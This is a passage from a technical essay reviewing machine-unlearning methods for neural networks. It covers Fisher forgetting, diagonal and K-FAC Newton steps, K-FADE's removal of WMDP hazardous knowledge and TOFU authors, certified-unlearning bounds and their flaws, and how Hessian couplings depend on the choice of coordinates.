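where n is a vector of standard normal noise and c sets its strength. The noise is largest where the retained loss is flattest. A direction with a ten-thousandth of the curvature gets ten times as much noise.

In logistic regression, the full formula made the distributions of unlearned and retrained models overlap almost perfectly. For networks, Golatkar and colleagues replaced H_R with F, the diagonal Fisher matrix of the retained set, and found it too inaccurate for a Newton step. They therefore left the parameters where they were and added only the noise:

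θ* + c·F^(−1/4)n

Fisher forgetting adds the most noise to the weights that matter least for the retained images, including any that matter only for the forgotten ones. The noise averages to zero, so it doesn't move the model towards the retrained one, and the method relies on the two already being close. The paper's formula omits n, presumably by mistake.

The tests used a small convolutional network and removed either 100 images of one class or the whole class. Lacuna-10 is a set of photographs of ten celebrities. The table gives error rates averaged over three seeds. The original network made no errors on either the forget set or the retained set.

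| Data removed | Retraining: forget set | Retraining: retained set | Fisher: forget set | Fisher: retained set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacuna-10, 100 images | 15.3% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| Lacuna-10, one class | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 images | 19.3% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10, one class | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 2.6% |

On the 100 Lacuna images, the noise hurt performance on the forgotten photographs little more than on the retained ones. However, the networks took longer to relearn the forgotten images than networks treated with simpler methods, such as training on random labels. This suggests the noise removed information from the weights as well as changing the outputs.

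Golatkar and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on the information left in the weights. It was below 1 nat (about 1.4 bits) for the logistic regression, but for the networks it was 3,300 nats after removing 100 Lacuna images and 458,100 nats after removing a CIFAR-10 class. Even the smaller bound allows about 48 bits per forgotten image, and one bit is enough to record whether an image was in the training data.

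### How small couplings add up

*Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (Bao, Lou and colleagues, 2025) uses a diagonal Newton step. The method multiplies the forget-set gradient by the inverse of the diagonal empirical Fisher matrix, then applies the update only to selected parts of the network, usually 10%. It accounts for couplings within each layer when choosing the parts, but not when calculating the step.

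One argument for keeping only the diagonal is that off-diagonal Fisher entries are usually smaller than diagonal ones by a factor of 1/√n, where n is the number of parameters. The argument relies on a 2019 paper by Amari, Karakida and Oizumi on random deep networks, which may differ from trained ones. But even if the factor is right, it doesn't justify ignoring the off-diagonal entries, because each row has n − 1 of them and their combined effect can still be large.

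Suppose a model has a million parameters, and every diagonal entry of its Hessian is 1 and every off-diagonal entry is 0.001. If all the parameters move by the same amount, the off-diagonal entries contribute 999,999 × 0.001 times that amount to the change in each gradient component, about 1,000 times as much as the diagonal entry does. The curvature in that direction is about 1,001. For a gradient pointing the same way, a step computed from the diagonal alone is therefore about 1,001 times as long as one computed from the full Hessian.

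Dropping the off-diagonal terms can cause large errors even when they are small and have random signs. Suppose the gradients of n examples each have n independent entries with random signs and an average square of 1. The off-diagonal entries of the curvature matrix then have a typical size of 1/√n and cancel in many sums. But the eigenvalues range from about 0 to 4, while the diagonal approximation treats all of them as 1. To justify dropping the off-diagonal entries by their individual size alone, one would have to show that each is much smaller than 1/n of the diagonal, so that even a whole row of them adds up to little.

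None of the experiments compares the diagonal step with one that includes couplings, so they don't show whether the couplings can safely be dropped. Bao and colleagues removed 128 random examples from BERT models and compared the results with retraining. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on the forget set was 85.94% after the diagonal update and 85.16% after retraining, a difference of one example. Accuracy on the retained set was 94.07% after the update and 97.95% after retraining. Updating only 10% of the parts barely changed these figures.

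The step sizes suggest that the diagonal update is too long. Bao and colleagues average the Fisher matrix over the examples but sum the forgotten gradients, so the step size in the Newton formula should be 1 divided by the number of retained examples. That would be 10⁻⁶ for a million examples, and larger for smaller data sets. For the full update, they searched step sizes from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷. Either the missing couplings or the empirical Fisher matrix's underestimate of the curvature would explain the need for shorter steps.

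### Gauss–Newton steps for language models

In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) keep many of the couplings within each layer. Their method, K-FADE, tries to make a language model less likely to produce the text in the forget set while changing its other outputs as little as possible. It maximises

L_F(θ) − γ·KL_R(θ)

where L_F is the loss on the forget set and γ sets the balance between the two goals. KL_R is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence on the retained set, a measure of how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from the original ones.

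The divergence is zero at the current parameters and can't be negative, so its slope there is zero too. For a small step δ, it is about ½δᵀGδ, where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix of the retained set. Replacing L_F with its slope gives the objective

g_Fᵀδ − (γ/2)δᵀGδ

which is largest at δ = G⁻¹g_F/γ. This step has the direction of the Newton-step update, with G in place of the Hessian. Like the PBRF, it doesn't require a fully trained model but can preserve outputs that retraining would have changed. (One equation in the paper has the opposite sign, but the algorithm correctly moves uphill on the forget-set loss.)

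To set the step length, McKinney and colleagues calculate r = (G + λI)⁻¹g_F and move the parameters by α·r/√(g_Fᵀr). When the damping λ is small, the predicted divergence is α²/2 for any forget set. This rule limits the predicted change in the outputs and allows long moves along directions that hardly affect them, whereas cubic regularisation limits how far the parameters move.

They chose K-FAC and EK-FAC over Gauss–Newton products because an iterative solver using those products usually estimates curvature from small batches and could miss side effects on the rest of the retained data. K-FAC collects its averages once over a large set and can reuse them for other requests on the same model. They update only the weights in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and leave the attention weights unchanged.

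### Hazardous knowledge and fictitious authors

The first test used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. K-FADE removed knowledge about biology and cybersecurity from Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, taking four steps on each subject with EK-FAC and changing only layers 3 to 6. The retained set was mainly Wikipedia text, chosen as a reference rather than taken from the model's own training data, so this test couldn't compare the result with a retrained model.

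The baselines, RMU and ELM, don't use second-order information. RMU disrupts the model's internal activations on the forget set, while ELM steers the model's answers away from the unwanted knowledge. MMLU measures general knowledge, and MT-Bench scores the quality of written answers out of 10. The last column gives the divergence from the original model's answers to 30,000 varied instructions.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench | Divergence |
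|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 7.2 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 6.91 | 0.029 |

All three methods brought accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing. K-FADE changed other answers less, with just over half of RMU's divergence. It still had serious side effects on related topics, and the model produced gibberish when asked how a virus enters a host cell.

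The second test was closer to the usual standard for unlearning. McKinney and colleagues removed 5% or 10% of the fictitious authors in TOFU from Llama-2-7B and compared the result with a model fine-tuned without them. "Forget quality" is the p-value from a test for differences between the two models in the probability they assign to correct answers relative to incorrect ones. A value near 1 means the test found almost no difference. Utility combines several measures of performance on other questions. The last two columns give the overlap between answers and reference answers, from 0 to 1.

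| Authors removed | Method | Forget quality | Utility | Overlap, retained set | Overlap, forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Retraining | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 5% | SimNPO | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 5% | K-FADE | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| 10% | Retraining | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| 10% | SimNPO | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 10% | SOUL | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
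| 10% | K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

SimNPO uses only gradients, and SOUL uses a diagonal curvature estimate. K-FADE did much better than either on forget quality, with a single K-FAC step. But the comparison favored K-FADE, because McKinney and colleagues tried a range of step sizes for it and used default settings for SimNPO and SOUL. They reported the K-FADE run with the highest product of forget quality and utility, a choice that requires a retrained model.

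The utility score also doesn't show how much worse the answers about the remaining authors became. After removing 10% of the authors, K-FADE's answers about the rest overlapped with the references by only 0.52, compared with 0.98 for the retrained model. The quadratic approximation didn't predict this. At the largest step size, α = 0.011, it gives a divergence of α²/2, or about 0.00006, which is far too small to change so many answers. Unless the software scales the matrix differently, either the step went beyond the region where the approximation holds or K-FAC underestimated the curvature along the step.

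After 200 steps of further training on harmless biology papers, the unlearned Zephyr model recovered nearly all of its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. RMU and ELM models recovered even when the further training used unrelated Wikipedia text, which suggests that they still contained the knowledge. K-FADE resisted this recovery better. Adding the original K-FADE update to the fine-tuned parameters lowered accuracy again, so a company that controls the weights could repeat the removal with little compute. The method can't protect a model whose weights are public.

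McKinney and colleagues acknowledge that K-FADE has no formal guarantee, that their comparison with retraining covers only fine-tuning data, and that the model becomes less fluent on forgotten topics. Computation is less of an obstacle. They fitted EK-FAC to models with up to 14 billion parameters, in time that grew roughly in proportion to model size, and note that earlier work had applied it to one with 52 billion. But on a smaller model, fitting EK-FAC to all the retained data took about as long as retraining on the TOFU data, though K-FAC, or EK-FAC with fewer examples, was faster.

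### Whether better curvature gives better estimates

Wang and colleagues compared influence estimates from EK-FAC with those from their more accurate solver, at the same damping. They judged both by the linear datamodeling score, which tests predictions for models trained on random halves of the data. The solver did better in almost every setting. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the score was about 0.25 with EK-FAC and 0.6 with the solver, although the higher score was also partly due to averaging over several networks. The improvement was probably so large there because EK-FAC makes extra assumptions about convolutional layers.

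In a separate test on MNIST and FashionMNIST, removing the low-curvature directions from the estimates lowered the score substantially. So although these directions can make a Newton step dangerously long, they also contain information that influence estimates depend on. Heavy damping and early stopping both suppress that information.

These results support using more accurate curvature estimates, but they don't isolate the effect of the off-diagonal terms, because replacing EK-FAC with Gauss–Newton products both restores the couplings between layers and corrects errors within layers. Sindlinger and colleagues' comparison on language models has a similar problem. Their simplest method replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which discards the diagonal as well as the couplings.

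Hong and colleagues removed one part of the curvature at a time. They trained fully connected networks, small enough that the full Hessian could be calculated, on 1,617 images of digits. They retrained about 5,000 times per setting to measure the true effects. The table shows how much each simplification contributed to the total drop in the datamodeling score for a depth-8 network. A negative share means the score rose.

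| Simplification | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs | After 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss–Newton matrix | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Dropping couplings between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Full matrix for each layer to EK-FAC | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

The second row isolates the effect of dropping off-diagonal terms, because that step sets the couplings between layers to zero and leaves every other entry unchanged. The step lowered the score at all three stages. However, the 47% is a share of a smaller total, because the differences between methods had narrowed by then. After 100 epochs, the share was 9% in the shallowest network and about 25% in the deeper ones, and the couplings between layers grew strongly with depth. Some theory predicts that such couplings become relatively small when a model has many possible outputs, as language models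 do, but the theory covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer at random initialisation.

The size of the numerical error poorly predicted its effect on the score. After 1,000 epochs, dropping the couplings between layers caused only 8% of the total error in the inverse but nearly half of the drop in the score. Hong and colleagues didn't test a plain diagonal matrix, so their results don't show the effect of also dropping all the couplings within each layer.

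McKinney and colleagues compared curvature estimates with and without off-diagonal terms for unlearning. They removed 10% of the TOFU authors from Phi-1.5, a small language model, in one step, changing only the curvature estimate and trying many step sizes for each. At the same divergence on the retained set, K-FAC and EK-FAC gave much better forget quality than a diagonal matrix. The diagonal method could reach high forget quality, but only with a much larger loss of utility.

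K-FAC's better result is the strongest evidence here that couplings within a layer matter for unlearning. The comparison is imperfect because K-FAC also changes the diagonal entries, replacing measured values with products of averages. That should make its diagonal less accurate, so the couplings are the most likely reason it did better. Repeating the step with the off-diagonal entries deleted from the K-FAC matrix would settle the question.

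## Certified unlearning for non-convex networks

K-FADE has no formal guarantee, and the removal certificates for convex models don't carry over to networks. Those certificates rely on retraining having only one possible result, which must be close to the unlearned model if the gradient on the retained data is small. A network's loss has many minima, so retraining may end at a distant one even if another is close to the unlearned model.

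In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2023) prove their certificate only for convex losses, although they also tried the method on deep networks. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) set out to prove a certificate for deep networks in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*. They corrected some of the mathematics in an April 2026 revision.

### A Newton bound without convexity

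Let r be the distance between the trained and retrained parameters, and suppose that moving the parameters by a distance of 1 changes the Hessian by at most M. A Newton step with the retained Hessian, averaged over examples, then misses the retrained model by at most

(M/2)·‖H_R⁻¹‖·r²

where ‖H_R⁻¹‖ is the largest factor by which the inverse can lengthen a vector. In a network, this factor can be enormous because of near-zero eigenvalues, and r can be large too. Zhang and colleagues limit each of them with a change to the method:

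- They add damping λ, larger than the size of any eigenvalue of the Hessian, so that every damped eigenvalue is positive. They call this a local convex approximation.
- They keep the length of the parameter vector at or below C during both training and retraining, by scaling it back whenever it gets longer. Any two such models are at most 2C apart, whichever minima they reach.

If μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the undamped Hessian, the distance to the retrained model after the step is at most

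r(Mr/2 + λ)/(μ + λ) ≤ 2C(MC + λ)/(μ + λ)

The term with M accounts for the change in the Hessian, and the λ in the numerator accounts for damping, which shortens the step. The proof assumes that the gradient on the retained data is zero at the retrained model, which may not hold if the limit on length stopped training early. A second version of the bound allows for a nonzero gradient.

But the distance was r before any update. The bound is smaller than r only if μ is greater than Mr/2, meaning the loss curves upwards by more than that in every direction. The Hessians of trained networks are degenerate and usually have some negative eigenvalues, so they don't meet this condition at any level of damping. When μ is zero or negative, the final bound is never below 2C, the distance guaranteed without an update. More damping lowers the bound towards 2C only because it shrinks the update towards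 zero.

As in the cubic method, heavy damping removes most of the information about couplings between parameters. Because λ exceeds every eigenvalue, the step along any direction in which the loss curves upwards is within a factor of two of a gradient descent step with a learning rate of 1/λ.

### Estimating the inverse

Large networks also require an approximate inverse Hessian. Zhang and colleagues use the same random-sampling method as Koh and Liang and run it for 1,000 rounds. They also replace the gradient on the retained data with a multiple of the gradient on the forget set, which takes less computation. On a small fully connected network, their method was 470 times faster than solving with the exact Hessian.

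The approximation adds another term to the bound, and the revised paper corrects this term. It was too small by a factor of λ + L, where L is the largest possible curvature of any example's loss. The corrected theorem also requires a minimum number of rounds. According to a footnote, the correction doesn't affect the paper's conclusions, but it changes the numbers a great deal. The table shows the published bounds for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, next to the measured distance between the unlearned and retrained parameters.

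| Damping | Published bound | Measured distance | Measured distance, no limit on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,078 | 26.515 | 46.894 |
| 10 | 390 | 26.184 | 46.759 |
| 100 | 78 | 26.172 | 46.724 |
| 1,000 | 47 | 26.169 | 46.709 |
| 10,000 | 44 | 26.169 | 46.704 |

These bounds match the old formula. The corrected formula gives a bound above 2,000 in every row, and adding damping no longer brings the bound close to 2C, which is 40 here.

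A simpler argument avoids the problem. A company can measure the length s of the step it has taken, and the unlearned model is at most 2C + s from the retrained one. This bound holds for any step and doesn't depend on M, L, μ or the quality of the approximate inverse. However, it doesn't get tighter when the Newton step is more accurate.

The measured distances also provide little evidence that the Hessian-based step moves the model toward the retrained one. At a damping of 10,000 the step is negligible, so the measured distance of 26.169 is roughly the distance between the original and retrained models. Less damping allows longer steps, but none of them brought the model closer. Two perpendicular vectors of length 18.5 would also be about 26.2 apart, so the two training runs may have ended in unrelated parts of parameter space. If so, a quadratic approximation around the original model could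 hardly predict the retrained one.

### Constants chosen by hand

A certificate computed from the theorem is valid only if the constants used are no smaller than the true ones, or no larger in the case of μ. M, L and μ are hard to compute for a deep network, so Zhang and colleagues set M and L to 1 and μ to 0. But they measured a Hessian norm of about 12.1 on random batches for the fully connected network on MNIST, and L must be at least that large. They also set the damping for this network to 1, although the theorem requires it to exceed the Hessian's norm.

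They argue that the certificate holds for any choice of constants but that its calculated level, ε, may be imprecise. Any amount of Gaussian noise gives some valid ε, because the models are at most a fixed distance apart. If the constants are too favourable, however, the calculated ε is too low, and the company promises a stronger guarantee than it has proved.

In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues first chose a noise level that preserved accuracy, then calculated ε. The theorem requires a standard deviation of at least

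σ = Δ·√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε

where Δ is the error bound. The table applies this formula to their settings, using the first bound above, so it leaves out the error from approximating the inverse.

| Network and data | C | Damping | σ | Error bound | Bound with no update | ε at δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 220 | 20 | 49,000 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 200 | 0.001 | 44 | 40 | 99,000 |
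| ResNet-18, house numbers | 20 | 2,000 | 0.001 | 40.4 | 40 | 91,000 |

The paper gives an ε of 100 to 5,000 for δ between 0.1 and 1, which is hard to reconcile with these settings. Even ε = 100 would allow an outcome to be about 10⁴³ times more likely under one procedure than under the other, and any method satisfies the definition at δ = 1. The formula is also valid only for ε below 1. As Zhang and colleagues note, larger values need extra noise, and the exact condition for Gaussian noise gives an ε of almost a billion for the CIFAR-10 network.

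The April 2026 revision also changes which models the guarantee compares. In the first version, Zhang and colleagues compared the noisy unlearned model with the retrained model itself. If retraining always produces the same parameters, no amount of Gaussian noise can satisfy that definition, because the retrained model has to vary randomly too. The revision therefore follows Sekhari and colleagues and also applies the unlearning procedure to the retrained model, so that both models receive the same noise.

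Because the certificate is not meaningful, the evidence for the method comes from ordinary tests. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,000 random images from each network. On CIFAR-10, the update lowered the F1 score on those images from 88.0% to 87.8%, while retraining lowered it to 82.7%. On the other two data sets, the update moved the score a little over halfway to the retrained model's, but the original and retrained scores differed by only about one percentage point, similar to the variation between seeds. The method was more than ten times faster than retraining.

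### The size of the noise

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each of d parameters has a length of about σ√d. For the ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, σ = 0.001 gives a length of 3.3, and the σ of 0.01 used on MNIST would give 33.

The predicted change was far smaller than the noise. To remove 1,000 of the 73,257 house numbers, the update divides their average gradient by about 72, and the damping divides it by at least another 2,000 along directions in which the loss curves upwards. If the average gradient has a length of 1, the step is about 0.000007 long, and the noise is nearly half a million times longer. Leaving out the step, or reversing it, would produce almost the same distribution of models. Any certificate for this update would therefore hold almost equally well for a wrong prediction of the same length.

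Noise has to be longer than the error it hides, because it spreads over every direction and only its component along the error helps to conceal it. By the formula above, the noise is longer than the error bound by a factor of

√d·√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε

At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise is about 136 times as large as the error bound for a linear classifier with 784 weights, and about 16,000 times as large for a network with 11 million. In that network, the noise is smaller than the predicted change only if the error bound is less than 1/16,000 of the change.

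Convex models can meet this kind of requirement. In the earlier example with a million training examples and 100 parameters, removing one example took a Newton step of length 10⁻⁵, with an error of about 10⁻¹⁰. The noise needed to hide that error would have a length of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is 1/2,000 of the step's length. A certificate with so little noise depends on an accurate Newton step, because without the step the model would be 100,000 times further from the retrained one.

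### Noisy fine-tuning without a quadratic

A certificate does not need the Newton step if that step contributes nothing to the bound. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the original model on the retained set and add noise at every step. They make no assumptions about the loss or the original training algorithm. Earlier noise-based methods for non-convex losses required a known limit on how fast the gradient changes, which is hard to compute for a modern network.

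One version starts by shrinking the parameter vector to length C₀ if it is longer. Each step then uses a gradient from the retained data, clipped to length C₁, with learning rate γ, and adds Gaussian noise. To see why this works, imagine running the same procedure from the retrained model. The two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart, and clipping ensures that each step adds at most 2γC₁ to the gap. The noise from all the steps together has to hide the final gap. After T steps without weight decay, this requires a variance per step of

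σ² = 9 log(1/δ)·(C₀ + γC₁T)²/(ε²T)

The per-step noise variance is smallest when T = C₀/(γC₁), where it equals 36γC₀C₁ log(1/δ)/ε². Adding all the noise at once would need a variance of about 8C₀² log(1/δ)/ε², which is far larger when the learning rate is small. But the per-step variances add up to 36C₀² log(1/δ)/ε², so the total is higher than when all the noise is added at once. The advantage of spreading out the noise is that training on the retained data can repair some of the damage between steps. Weight decay also helps, because each step then multiplies the existing gap by 1 − γλ, where λ is now the strength of the weight decay.

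A second version shrinks the whole parameter vector to a fixed length at each step before adding noise. Each step then reduces δ by a constant factor, so the number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

Koloskova and colleagues tested both versions at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, a much stricter standard than Zhang and colleagues reached. They removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10 from a network with 20,000 parameters, using fewer than 100 noisy steps followed by ordinary fine-tuning. The table lists how many epochs each method needed to reach a given accuracy.

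| Accuracy | Retraining | Noise added once | Clipped gradients | Clipped parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

The saving was smaller for a new three-layer network on top of a pretrained ResNet-18 with frozen layers. Unlearning in the new layers took 32 epochs to reach 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while retraining took 34. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that the noise makes the method harder to use on models with very many parameters.

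They attribute the faster recovery to useful information that survives the noisy stage, but their guarantee limits how much can survive. The proof assumes only that neither of the two starting points is longer than C₀, so it also applies when the second is an untrained network. At ε = 1, anything the method achieves almost every time from the trained model, it must also achieve at least 37% of the time from an untrained one. Later fine-tuning can't change this because it doesn't use the forgotten data or the original model again.

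In the paper's example of a quick recovery, C₀ is 20 and γλ is 0.5, so each step halves the existing parameters. After 30 steps, the original model contributes a vector at most 0.00000002 long and the clipped gradients contribute at most 0.2, while the accumulated noise is about 40 long. The network still overtook retraining within about one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning, but its original parameters are unlikely to be the reason. The scale of the random starting point could explain the gain, as could the choice of settings, since the best settings differed between compute budgets. Running the same procedure from an untrained network would test this. Loosening ε from 1 to 10 made very little difference, which also suggests that surviving information wasn't the main source of the gain.

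The same limit applies to any certificate that treats the retrained model as an arbitrary point within a distance C of zero. With C = 20, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, adding noise once to a ResNet-18 requires a σ of 194. The noise vector would have a norm of about 640,000, compared with at most 20 for the model's parameter vector. Such a certificate is valid however many minima the loss has, because the noise erases nearly everything the model learned, including what it learned from the retained data.

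### Following one training path

An unlearning method can keep more of the original model only if there is reason to expect the retrained model to be close to it. In *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide that reason by assuming that retraining starts from the same initial parameters and uses the same batches without the forgotten examples, with the same ratio of learning rate to batch size. The method then has to predict where that particular run ends, rather than whichever minimum another run might find.

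One method keeps a vector for each training example that estimates how the final parameters would change without that example. It updates every vector at each step of the original training, using the formula from unrolled differentiation with the Hessian of the current batch. Because all the examples are tracked during training, a deletion request doesn't require replaying the training.

When a deletion request arrives, Qiao and colleagues add the stored vectors of the forgotten examples to the parameters, then add noise for the certificate. They report that removal takes milliseconds.

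The method never forms or inverts a Hessian, and it doesn't require the model to have converged. With n examples and d parameters, it stores nd numbers, while a Newton method that saves its Hessian stores d². For 50,000 images and 11 million parameters, that is about 2.2 terabytes instead of 484. The preparation takes on the order of n²d operations, roughly n times as many as training, which is comparable to retraining without each image in turn. The stored vectors are more useful than those retrained models would be, though, because they can be added together to delete two images at once.

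As with influence functions, the price of additivity is that the sum ignores interactions between the forgotten examples.

Qiao and colleagues give an error of order mρⁿ for removing m of n training examples, where ρ is a constant below 1. Earlier Newton methods give m²/n² under the same regularity conditions. The new rate can't hold for every model trained to its minimum. In least squares trained to convergence on full batches, the stored vector becomes the influence step, which falls short of the true change by a fraction equal to the example's leverage. With d parameters, leverage is typically about d/n, which shrinks much more slowly than ρⁿ as n grows.

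They state that their guarantee also covers non-convex losses. However, a factor below 1 is plausible only if later training shrinks the differences that earlier steps created. Where the loss curves downwards, the differences grow. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of −1, a difference grows by 1% per step, which multiplies it by about 21,000 over 1,000 steps. Schioppa and colleagues measured the same kind of growth between training runs with identical batches. Fixing the path solves the problem of choosing among minima, but it doesn't keep the two runs close.

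### Forget sets that are not random samples

Both Zhang and colleagues and Koloskova and colleagues removed random images. Real requests may be less evenly spread, for example if everyone from one hospital withdraws their scans. The gradients of similar examples add up, so the retrained model is further from the original.

Certificates based on 2C or C₀ don't weaken in this case, because they don't depend on the forget set. Zhang and colleagues' bound is the same whether one image or half the data is removed. They present this as an advantage when deletion requests arrive in sequence. In their experiment, they removed 10,000 images of house numbers from the ResNet-18 in ten rounds without having to raise the worst-case distance.

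A bound that relies on an accurate Newton step weakens as the parameters move farther, because the error grows with the square of the distance. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, which raised this problem for Newton-based guarantees in 2026, replaces the single step with repeated Newton updates in a trust region, the limited area around the current parameters where the method relies on the quadratic approximation. After each update, the method builds a new approximation there.

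The basic error bound shows why it is useful both to repeat the Newton step and to limit its size. Suppose that M is 1 and that the inverse Hessian never lengthens a vector. If the retrained model is a distance of 1 away, the bound on the remaining distance falls to 0.5 after one Newton step, 0.125 after two and 0.008 after three. If it is a distance of 3 away, the bound rises to 4.5 after one step and to about 10 after two, so repetition alone doesn't help. Limiting each step keeps the update where its approximation is reliable, but requires more steps, each with a new gradient and a new linear system to solve.

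Repeated local steps can correct for a changing Hessian, but they still start from the original model and descend the loss on the retained data. If retraining without a whole class would reach a different minimum, the updates can converge and still end far from the retrained model. Certifying a network therefore requires either assuming that retraining ends in the same region or adding enough noise to cover the case where it doesn't.

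## Whether a quadratic model explains what unlearning changes

When a Newton step reaches the retrained model, the Hessian used in the step seems to explain the change because it shows which parameters had to move together. The earlier three-point example casts doubt on this, since rewriting the parameters made the coupling disappear. But there are further arguments for treating the Hessian as an explanation.

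### The case for the Hessian as an explanation

In that example, removing a moves the parameters from (2, −1) to (0, 0), although the loss on a has no slope along θ₂. The change in θ₂ comes from its coupling to θ₁ in the retained Hessian H_R, which has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). When θ₁ falls by 2, the coupling of 1 changes the slope of the retained loss along θ₂ by −2. The curvature along θ₂ is 2, so θ₂ has to rise by 1 to bring that slope back to zero.

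This account also predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the model. If we hold θ₂ at −1 and retrain only θ₁, the Hessian predicts that θ₁ will stop at 1 instead of 0 and that the retained loss will be 1/2 instead of 0. Both predictions are correct, and we couldn't have made them just by observing that θ₁ fell while θ₂ rose.

Experiments on networks also provide some support. Hong and colleagues got worse influence estimates when they dropped the couplings between layers, and McKinney and colleagues found that unlearning worked less well with a diagonal matrix than with K-FAC. Good predictions therefore need information from the couplings.

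### Coupling depends on the coordinates

We can also describe the same change using the eigenvectors of H_R, which are about (0.53, 0.85), with eigenvalue 2.62, and (0.85, −0.53), with eigenvalue 0.38. If we use positions along these two directions as the parameters, the Hessian is diagonal and neither parameter compensates for the other. The model moves by −0.20 along the steep direction and by −2.23 along the flat one, and each movement depends only on the slope and curvature in its own direction.

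The table compares this description with the original parameters and with the earlier choice, u = θ₁ + θ₂ and v = θ₂. Each step is converted back to (θ₁, θ₂).

| Coordinates | Coupling | Newton step | Diagonal step | Newton step, damping of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ and θ₂ | 1 | (−2, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−0.6, 0.2) |
| u and v | 0 | (−2, 1) | (−2, 1) | (−1, 0.5) |
| Eigenvectors | 0 | (−2, 1) | (−2, 1) | (−0.6, 0.2) |

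Only the undamped Newton step is the same in every row. To see why, let the new parameters be Aθ for an invertible matrix A. The chain rule turns the gradient g into A⁻ᵀg and the Hessian H into A⁻ᵀHA⁻¹, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. The new step is then

(A⁻ᵀHA⁻¹)⁻¹A⁻ᵀg = A·H⁻¹g

which is the old step written in the new coordinates. With damping λ, the same calculation gives A(H + λAᵀA)⁻¹g. Damping in the new coordinates therefore acts like λAᵀA in the old ones. A rotation leaves it unchanged, because AᵀA is then the identity matrix, but stretching or skewing the coordinates doesn't.

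Even the undamped step changes if the new coordinates are a curved function of the old ones. For example, if the retained loss is ½θ² and θ starts at 2, the Newton step lands on the minimum at 0. If we write θ as eˢ, the step lowers s by 0.5, and θ ends at 1.21. The influence function depends slightly less on the choice of coordinates. If training has reached a stationary point, its initial velocity describes the same movement in any smooth coordinates, but following that velocity in a straight line leads to different endpoints in different coordinates.

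Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) found the same problem in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, while studying whether flat minima help networks perform well on new data. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves every output unchanged. But it divides the Hessian entries within the first layer by α² and multiplies those within the second layer by α². They prove that such rescaling can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large.

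The two networks make identical predictions and are equally good results of training, but the same damped unlearning update can make their predictions differ. If α is 10, damping of 0.001 in the rescaled network has the same effect as damping of 0.1 on the original's first layer and 0.00001 on its second.

The best reply is in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023), which argues that the inconsistency arises because researchers leave out the metric, a matrix G that defines distances between parameter settings. They usually take G to be the identity matrix and forget to convert it when they change coordinates. If they convert it, the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H stay the same. In the coordinates u and v, H_R is the identity matrix, but the metric has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), so G⁻¹H_R again has eigenvalues of 2.62 and 0.38. Replacing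 λI with λG also fixes the damping.

With the metric included, the curvature no longer depends on the choice of coordinates, but the couplings still do, because the individual entries of G⁻¹H change with the coordinates. The choice of metric also remains open, since any positive-definite matrix qualifies. Measuring distance by changes in the model's outputs would be natural, but the Fisher matrix, which does this, is singular in networks with more parameters than they need. Kristiadi and colleagues leave symmetries such as the rescaling of ReLU layers for future work.

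One could answer that a network's weights aren't arbitrary coordinates, because ReLU acts on each hidden unit separately and most ways of mixing the units would change the architecture. Rescaling is still possible, but dividing each coupling by the square root of the product of the two corresponding diagonal entries cancels the effect of rescaling. I find this the most promising defence of couplings between weights, though it makes them facts about one way of building the model.

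Couplings between examples are more robust. The matrix K, which corrects the influence function for group removal, has an entry of 1/3 for a and b in all three rows of the table. We can therefore use the quadratic model to describe how removing one example changes the effect of removing another, without making claims about individual parameters.

### Reaching the same endpoint in different ways

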